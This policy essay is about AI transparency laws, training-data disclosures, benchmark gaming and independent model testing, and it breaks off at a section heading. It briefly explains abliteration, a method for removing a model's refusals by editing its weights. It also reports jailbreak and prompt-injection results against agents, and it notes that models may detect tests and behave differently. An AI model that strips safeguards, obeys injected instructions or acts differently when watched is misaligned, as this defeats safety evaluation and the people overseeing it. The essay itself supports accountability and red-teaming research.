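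A broad ruling for xAI would affect much more than training data disclosure. LawAI, a legal research group, warns that parts of xAI's speech argument would call into question California's frontier AI law, New York's RAISE Act and ordinary disclosure rules in finance. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the case could undermine such laws even if the company, now called SpaceXAI, loses. The Open Markets Institute, one of several groups that have filed briefs supporting California, calls transparency "a prerequisite for accountability, competition, and democratic oversight", which is close to reading (a), that no governance works without public disclosure.

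xAI's property claim would be much weaker if developers gave the same information to a regulator in confidence, because their rivals would never see it. Confidential reporting could replace AB 2013 for some purposes, such as checking for illegal material. But California's legal defence depends on the law helping consumers, who can't compare products using information that only a regulator sees.

### What the published summaries reveal

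OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's public systems in a few short paragraphs. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) describes Anthropic's version as more structured and predicts that many other developers will model their summaries on these two. Both companies acknowledge that their data may include personal information. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic adds that internet material may incidentally contain such information and that the company does not use it to identify people. xAI's California disclosure also lists only broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material.

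The European Union asks for more. Developers fill in its template for a particular model, with separate fields for public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) shows how one company completed it.

| | OpenAI, under California's law | xAI, on the EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | All public systems together | Grok 4.5 |
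| Amount of data | Trillions of tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Kinds of source | Public data, partners, users, human trainers, synthetic data | Public data, licensed data, other third parties, users, contractors, synthetic data |
| Websites or datasets named | None | None |
| Dates | Collection since about 2018, first use in 2021 | Crawling from January 2024 to June 2026 |

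An illustrator who wants to know whether OpenAI trained on her drawings learns only that the data may include copyrighted work. The EU form gives rights holders slightly more information. xAI names its crawler, the program that collects web pages, and gives the dates it ran, so website owners can check their records for its visits. xAI also reports licensing deals with rights holders for text and images but none for audio or video, although it trained on more than a million hours of each. Record labels and film studios can infer that xAI had no direct licences from companies like them. That doesn't prove infringement, since xAI also obtained audio and video from other third parties.

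Researchers get less from the two summaries, neither of which addresses contamination. A group of AI researchers told the appeals court that undisclosed data can conceal contamination, among other problems, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). The top size band on the EU form has no upper limit, so "more than 10 trillion tokens" could describe datasets of very different sizes. xAI reports "strong English coverage" without giving the share of any language. Even Bernal's hypothetical consumer could not learn from either summary whether a model was trained on any particular medical data.

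Some of the statements are also hard to interpret. OpenAI dates its first use of the datasets to 2021, yet it released its GPT-3 model in 2020. The date may refer only to systems that AB 2013 covers, but readers have no way to find out.

A competitor learns almost nothing from either document. xAI argued in January that its dataset sizes were a trade secret, then published size ranges for Europe in July. The two positions are compatible because the ranges are so wide. But AB 2013 also allows ranges, so this part of xAI's objection applies only if California insists on narrow ones.

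The two sets of rules differ less in practice than on paper. On the EU form, xAI was asked for a summary of the most relevant domain names crawled but gave types of site, such as patent databases and community sites. Asked to list large public datasets, it wrote that its main source was publicly available material from the internet. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 Update for Grok 4.6* (2026), published a month later, changed "social media posts" to "X social media posts", which names a platform the company owns. Companies will disclose more on a more detailed form only if someone rejects answers like these.

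There is no sign so far that any of these summaries led a regulator, a court or a customer to act. This is weak evidence against reading (d), that publication is enough by itself, because the summaries omit most of the facts anyone could have acted on. But it suggests that a duty to publish achieves little when the company decides how much detail to give.

### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

The best argument for going further comes from LAION-5B, a public dataset of image links and captions that developers used to train one of the first popular text-to-image models. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), who defend California's law in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, argue that the public knows about this only because outsiders could inspect it.

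AB 2013 would probably not have revealed the illegal material in LAION-5B. None of the law's twelve topics covers such material, and a developer could truthfully have described the dataset as publicly available images from the web. The EU form does have a field for the removal of illegal content. In it, xAI says it uses filters, keyword rules and automated classifiers, but not how much they caught or missed. Outsiders found the material in LAION-5B because they had the dataset itself.

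However, publishing a dataset also spreads its contents, so the openness that let researchers discover the illegal images had helped to distribute them. Anyone who downloaded the images behind the links could end up with the illegal ones, and a person looking for such images could use the list to find them. If the publisher later removes the links, earlier copies of the list still circulate.

The abuse images in LAION-5B could probably have been discovered even if the dataset had not been published. Investigators commonly search for known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints with those held by child-protection organisations, and a developer or an auditor can run the same comparison on a private dataset. But that requires access to the dataset and a reason to look, whereas LAION-5B could be checked without special access or the publisher's permission. The case is therefore good evidence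 for (b), that someone independent must have the information, and weaker evidence for (a).

### How the trade-secret objection changes with the level of detail

xAI argues in its appeal that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. This is hard to accept for broad categories. No competitor will change its plans on learning that Grok trained on public web pages and user conversations, and xAI has now published its categories in both California and Europe.

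The trade secret objection is stronger when a developer has to name its sources. If an unusual source is a public website, a rival can start copying it the same day. If the developer has an exclusive licence, the rival can't get the same data but may look for something similar. But rights holders need the names to ask for payment, and researchers need them to judge whether the sources are reliable. Some names are also less secret than companies imply, because a publisher that sold a licence knows about it and a website's operator can often see who crawls it. It would be reasonable to make developers name their largest sources but let them withhold an unusual one if they can explain to a regulator why it matters. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose "the sources or owners of the datasets", which could mean names or categories, and much of xAI's case depends on which California eventually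 demands.

xAI's claim is most convincing for mixing proportions, meaning how much of each kind of data goes into training. A developer has to find a good mixture by experiment, and a competitor who learned it could use the result without paying for the experiments. Most consumers and rights holders could do little with the figures. Researchers who study bias are an exception, since they would like to know, for instance, what share of the text is in each language. AB 2013 doesn't ask for proportions. It does ask for the size of the datasets, but sizes don't reveal the mixture, because a developer may train on some datasets several times and use only part of others. If a regulator needed the proportions, the developer could report them in confidence.

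A full list of the training data would let authors search for their own work and let researchers look for test questions or illegal images. It would also let a competitor rebuild much of the dataset, apart from the licensed and private parts. Neither California nor the EU template requires such a list. Most people who want it have a single question, such as whether it includes a certain book. A developer could offer a search tool to answer such questions, or an auditor could hold the list and answer them without publishing it. Competitors would learn much less this way, if somebody limited how many searches they could run. Rights holders would still have to trust that the list behind the search tool was complete, and only someone with access to the training data could check that.

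## Public benchmarks and how they are gamed

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that many developers run their models on so that people can compare the results. Developers usually advertise a new model with a table of these scores. Someone with a full list of the model's training data could check whether it included the test questions. Everyone else has to trust the published scores or look for suspicious signs in the model's answers.

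People use these scores to make decisions. The EU's AI Act lists benchmark results among the criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Buyers can rarely test competing models thoroughly, so they compare published scores. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, tracks scores on a public dashboard to inform debates about safety, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI also uses evaluations to make decisions under its own safety framework.

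A benchmark score that is too high costs buyers money, and one that is too low exempts a dangerous model from any safety rule that applies only above a certain score.

Developers can raise a score without improving the model in three main ways: training on the test, publishing only the best of many private tries, and choosing favourable test conditions. Only the first requires the questions, or something very like them, so the other two can work even if the questions stay secret.

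### Publishing the best of many tries

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, gets two anonymous answers and picks the better one. The site uses these votes to estimate each model's strength with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula also used to rate players in sports and online games. A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53 per cent of their contests, and one rated 100 points above should win about 64 per cent.

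Users write new prompts on the Arena every day, so a developer can't learn the questions in advance. But Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could test unreleased models there under code names, and that the site published a score only for the version they released. They counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta tested between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta's total was 43 when they included the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. The researchers could not see how the private variants had scored.

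Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. The Arena estimates strength from a limited number of votes, so every score contains some luck. Suppose that 27 variants all have a true strength of 1,300 points, and that luck moves each score up or down along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected value of the highest score is

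true strength + (standard deviation × c),

where c depends only on the number of tries. For 27 tries c is about 2.0, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 1,320 for a model worth 1,300. The expected gain is about 6 points with two tries, 15 with ten and 22 with fifty, so the first few extra tries help the most.

Ten points of noise is realistic. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points. If these are the usual 95 per cent margins, the standard deviation of each score is about 10 points. Four other models ranked between the two copies. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

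LMArena, which runs the Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the expected noise. This is true, but a developer who picks the best of many scores benefits from that noise.

LMArena's objection about the size of the effect is better. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing and reported about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena pointed out that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

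A rough calculation supports a gain of that size. If each vote is like a coin toss, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. The gain shrinks after release because new votes dilute the lucky early ones. If a model has 2,000 votes at release and receives 2,000 more, all equally weighted, half of the expected gain disappears.

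LMArena also argued that private testing helps developers find their best model, which is what a benchmark should do. This is fair to the extent that the variants really differ, as Meta's 27 presumably did, so the calculation does not show that Llama 4's score was 20 points too high. But the winning variant is the one Arena voters like best, and it may be no better in any other way.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model rose to second place on the leaderboard in April 2025, but users who tried it didn't think it was that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* says this may be because Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", that users could not get. This is worse for a buyer than a score raised 20 points by luck, because the score is for a different product.

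The two sides also disagree about who knew that private testing was possible. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies avoided the main issue, which is that companies have a reason to keep testing variants if they can hide bad scores.

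Private testing also gives a developer more of the users' prompts, which it can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 per cent. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions in the style of the Arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge instead of human votes, so the gain might not carry over to the Arena itself. Even so, the experiment shows that a developer can train for a test without seeing its questions.

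### Faulty and leaked coding tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects into tasks. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and must write its own fix. It succeeds if the fixed code passes tests hidden from the model. Some of the tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them in 2024 and kept 500. AI developers soon began to report their scores on this subset, SWE-bench Verified, whenever they released a leading model.

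The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that at least 59.4 per cent of these tasks, or about 82, were seriously flawed. In one task, the hidden tests look for a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs but the description mentions only one.

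These 82 tasks are 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent, and the record of 80.9 was already close to it. The 59 per cent fault rate applies only to the audited tasks. It cannot be extended to the whole benchmark because OpenAI audited the tasks that its model struggled with, which is where tests that reject correct answers would show up. The audit also does not show that the other 362 tasks are sound, because this method would tend to miss tests that are too lenient, which rarely cause failures.

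The audit also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which software version had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or of the official fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task and its fix when given only the task's ID.

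OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it did not estimate how many points this added to any model's score. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. Leaks can also differ between companies' models. A lead of two or three points on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that one model programs better than another.

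OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249 in a separate review. Meanwhile, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

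If 249 tasks are broken, 482 are sound. A model that scores 80.3 per cent passes 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair passes. On others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or already known the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

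A broken task can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so nobody can correct a reported 80 per cent by adding or subtracting 30 points. The rise from 23 to 80 per cent probably reflects some real progress, because the tasks had the same faults throughout. But leaked answers may have become more common, which makes it harder to tell how much of the rise is real.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day

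ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence, made ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and goal of each game by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertised a score of 99.9 per cent when OpenAI launched the model of that name in September 2026. On the same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that score and a second one, 62.7 per cent, both from games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished.

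ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it retains and which tools it can use. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The model was run in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning it does before it acts.

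| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. OpenAI's Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning set to "none" in the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort in the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also went from 30.2 per cent to completing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

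In July, OpenAI had argued for different test conditions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness at the time threw away a model's hidden reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. Changing these two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI uses the changed settings in its own products and thinks a test should match how people use a model.

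ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies, and because ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should manage without special help. It now publishes both results. Both are reasonable measures, but they measure different things, so comparing one with the other is misleading. Many reports did this when they compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage did too. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

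A test for a safety threshold needs the conditions under which a model performs best, since someone with bad intentions can use them too. A buyer comparing two models needs both tested under the same conditions. If a law names a benchmark but not a harness, a developer could accurately report 62.7 per cent to the regulator and 99.9 per cent to its customers.

Some published scores also changed after the launch. *Fortune*, whose findings TNW summarises, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found five altered figures. On one test, the rate at which Astra made things up went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back again. Sol's score on ExploitBench doubled to 11.5 per cent, based on a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves.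 Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was more forgiving, because scores often change in the last hours before a launch. He would like companies to explain what changed when they revise a figure, which would take little effort.

### Who holds the secret questions

Held-out tests guard against contamination, and government bodies that test for dangerous capabilities also need secrecy because some of their questions could help an attacker. But held-out tests do little to stop repeated tries or favourable conditions from inflating scores. Astra's two scores came from unpublished games and still caused confusion. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, even if they have never seen the questions.

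Keeping questions secret also requires trust in whoever holds them. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024 and kept almost entirely unpublished. Many people assumed that no developer could see the problems. In December OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model, and Epoch revealed only after that that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this either.

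Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing, for which OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch conceded that it should have told them more systematically.

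Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept to this, and neither could Epoch fully, at least at first. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the o3 score accurately, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems.

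A later test gave some reassurance. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, then had 48 unpublished problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had the solutions to 28 and Epoch had withheld the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the withheld problems (25 per cent) and three of the other 28 (11 per cent), the opposite of what cheating would produce. The numbers are too small to prove that OpenAI gained nothing from its access, but they give no evidence that it did.

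OpenAI could also benefit without training on any of the problems. A developer with the questions can test each new version of a model as often as it likes and keep the changes that raise the score. A promise not to train on the problems would not rule this out. Repeated tries create the same issue on the Arena, but here other developers did not have the same opportunity.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch released a new version that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Only twelve of the remaining 338 problems are public, so outsiders could hardly have discovered the scale of the errors, and they have to take Epoch's word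 that the new version is better.

Epoch AI has since tried another approach, a public benchmark of 68 mathematics problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so there were no answers to leak. As people publish solutions, Epoch plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends. This works well for mathematics, where experts can recognise a correct solution that they could not find themselves. It's harder to see how a buyer would test a medical chatbot this way.

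### How outsiders found the problems

Openness made much of this gaming possible. SWE-bench's tasks came from public projects, so any developer collecting training data could get the fixes and release notes. The Arena gave companies a public ranking to aim for and many of the prompts they needed to prepare for it.

Openness also helped outsiders find the gaming. Singh and colleagues drew mainly on votes and leaderboard records that the Arena had made public, and found the private variants by collecting about 5,800 battles from the live site. Any programmer can open the SWE-bench task about `get_annotation` and see whether OpenAI's complaint is justified. *Fortune* found the revised scores using only archived web pages. The FrontierMath mathematicians, by contrast, did not learn who was paying for their work until a contract allowed it to be disclosed.

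Openness did not lead to quick corrections, however. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI created, had been public for 18 months when OpenAI published its audit. Epoch corrected the mostly secret FrontierMath after about 19 months. OpenAI and Epoch took about equally long to find the errors, and openness mattered mainly because it let others check the findings.

The Arena dispute also gives some evidence on reading (c), that other arrangements can replace publication. The Cohere researchers first complained to the operators privately, in November 2024. The Arena published an account of its policies the next month, but Singh and colleagues still saw unequal treatment and many models under code names. After they published their paper, LMArena promised to state that every developer may test several variants. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released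 model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. It did not promise to publish the scores of the discarded variants, which the critics had wanted most. Publication apparently achieved something that the private complaint had not, though a regulator with the power to give orders might have achieved it without publication.

These corrections changed how people measure models. None of them forced a developer to repair, delay or withdraw a model, so they do not count as working governance in the sense used for the other cases. They do suggest that testers can keep the questions private but should publish the number of tries, the harness, the funding source and the names of everyone who has seen the questions. Readers can discount a score if they know it was the best of 27, and publishing that fact does not help any model pass the test.

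## Testing a model without its developer's cooperation

How well an outsider can check a published score also depends on access to the model. Some developers, including China's DeepSeek, let anyone download a model's weights, or trained parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through an app or an API, which lets other people's software send prompts and receive answers.

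### What a tester can do with the weights

A downloaded model doesn't change, so a tester can run it repeatedly, keep the file and let a critic run the same file a year later. With a closed service, the developer can withdraw the model. The developer can also update the model or adjust the filters around it between two runs, and the tester may not notice.

A tester who has the weights can also record the intermediate values a model computes as it processes a prompt, whereas API customers usually get only the answer. Researchers can search these values for patterns, such as one that appears when the model identifies a prompt as a test.

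A closed service typically has two layers of safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests (model-level safeguards) and adds separate programs that block dangerous prompts and answers (system-level safeguards). People who download a model get only the first layer, and they can remove it. In a method called abliteration, they compare the model's internal activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers, find the pattern associated with refusing, and edit the weights to suppress it. An attacker can do this too, so a worst-case test has to include it.

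The tester also does not need permission to publish. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* lists the licences of four Chinese model families. DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5, the latter from the Beijing company Z.ai, use the very permissive MIT License, and the other two families have licences that are almost as permissive.

Open weights don't reveal how the developer made the model. DeepSeek releases its weights but scored below average in the 2025 transparency index. Many people who can download a model also lack the hardware to run it. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (Brand and Lambert, *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, 2026). At one byte each, these take up 1,600 gigabytes, many times the memory of a single AI chip.

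### The US evaluation of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, tests AI models for the US government. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, and ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines instead of using the company's API, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

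The best US model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the US model solved over 20 per cent more. One US model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35 per cent less on average.

DeepSeek did much worse on security. CAISI tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, by exposing them to malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on US frontier models. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails or ran malware. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get past safeguards. R1-0528 then complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared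 with 8 per cent for the US models.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation a "political hit piece". He makes models without the usual refusals, so he has a stake in this. He pointed out that CAISI had found no spyware, and that a model running on the user's own computer sends nothing to China. NIST did not claim otherwise in its announcement, but it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who went well beyond what the tests measured when he said the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

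Hartford also complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. He overlooked gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI had released, but he was right that Meta's Llama and the French Mistral models were missing. With more open models in the comparison, readers could have judged whether weak safeguards were specific to DeepSeek or common among open models. They can't tell from the announcement, which gives only averages for the US models. CAISI also counted misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in the answers but did not run a matching test for misleading American narratives.

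His objection to the private benchmarks is harder to answer, because outsiders can't repeat those tests. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the public tests on the same DeepSeek and gpt-oss weights, but tests of GPT-5 and Opus 4 are repeatable only while the companies still offer those versions.

The evaluation apparently did little to deter users. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June 2026, and DeepSeek took a clear lead, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. DeepSeek might have grown faster without the warning, and many of these users may care more about price than jailbreaks. Still, CAISI had published the important facts and had no power over DeepSeek, so the case counts against reading (d), that publication is enough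 by itself.

### How far behind the open models are

CAISI (2026) later put V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier. It treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions, and assumed that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted all the results, then put ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The eight-month figure comes from V4 Pro's similarity to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

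| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 71% | 39 |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 78% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 79% | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 81% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 79% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 100% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 99% | 3 |
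| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 |

Brand and Lambert object that the first three benchmarks produce most of the gap. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the cyber benchmark and estimated the rest, PortBench is private, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. These three benchmarks carry about half the weight in V4 Pro's score, because CAISI weighted its five subjects equally and the three make up all of cyber, all of abstract reasoning and half of software.

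There is a good case for giving them that weight. Models that all score above 90 per cent are hard to tell apart, and OpenAI found leaks and faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. CAISI kept the PortBench tasks private and used unpublished ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so V4 Pro is unlikely to have trained on either. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks, which suggests that the agency wasn't trying to discredit DeepSeek.

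There is good evidence that V4 Pro was behind, but the estimated gap depends on the tests. CAISI found that the model looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. DeepSeek itself acknowledged a gap of three to six months in its paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. Brand and Lambert think all such comparisons use overly simple harnesses, but they disagree about the true gap.

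The gap in cyber skills matters most for security. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) fits the lower end of that range. GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to work on ten tasks that involved writing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, so an attacker who removed them could get more help than the tests suggest.

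CAISI did not need Z.ai's help because it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. For the American side of the capability comparison, it used versions of GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models that had system-level safeguards switched off and aren't available to the public. Outsiders can therefore repeat the public tests under the same conditions on the Chinese model but not on the American ones. The results apply only to the downloaded model, because Z.ai may add filters to its own service.

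The assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives some idea of what testers lose without the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it jointly a week after launch, before Moonshot released the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on one benchmark, the 41-task ExploitBench. They also had it attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

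The joint assessment scores GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent on ExploitBench, while CAISI had reported 21.4 per cent two weeks earlier. The assessment does not explain the difference, but the benchmark is public and anyone can download GLM-5.2, so an outsider could look for the cause without asking either institute.

### Permission to test a closed service

Testers of a closed service need an account, and the terms of use commonly forbid customers from bypassing the safeguards. Safety researchers have to try to bypass them, so they look like attackers to the company's monitoring software. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) warned that fear of lawsuits or suspended accounts was discouraging researchers from testing models and publishing the results.

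Longpre and colleagues did not think companies' own access programmes were enough, partly because the company decides who gets in. They asked companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour protects those testers' accounts from suspension. Since an attacker could also claim good faith, the proposal would let independent bodies such as universities vet researchers, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

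A follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), borrows from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually tell the company first and publish after it has had time to fix it. Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reports, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and a shared centre that sends each report to every developer it may concern. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, so telling only one company can leave the others exposed.

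Companies have adopted parts of this, mostly on their own terms. In August 2024 Anthropic offered selected testers up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous topics. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that would make its ChatGPT agent answer a set of dangerous biology questions, but it chose the participants and made them sign non-disclosure agreements. Such programmes can lead to repairs, which would support reading (b), that someone independent must have the information. They do little for researchers the company doesn't choose or who want to publish.

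### Nobody can take back released weights

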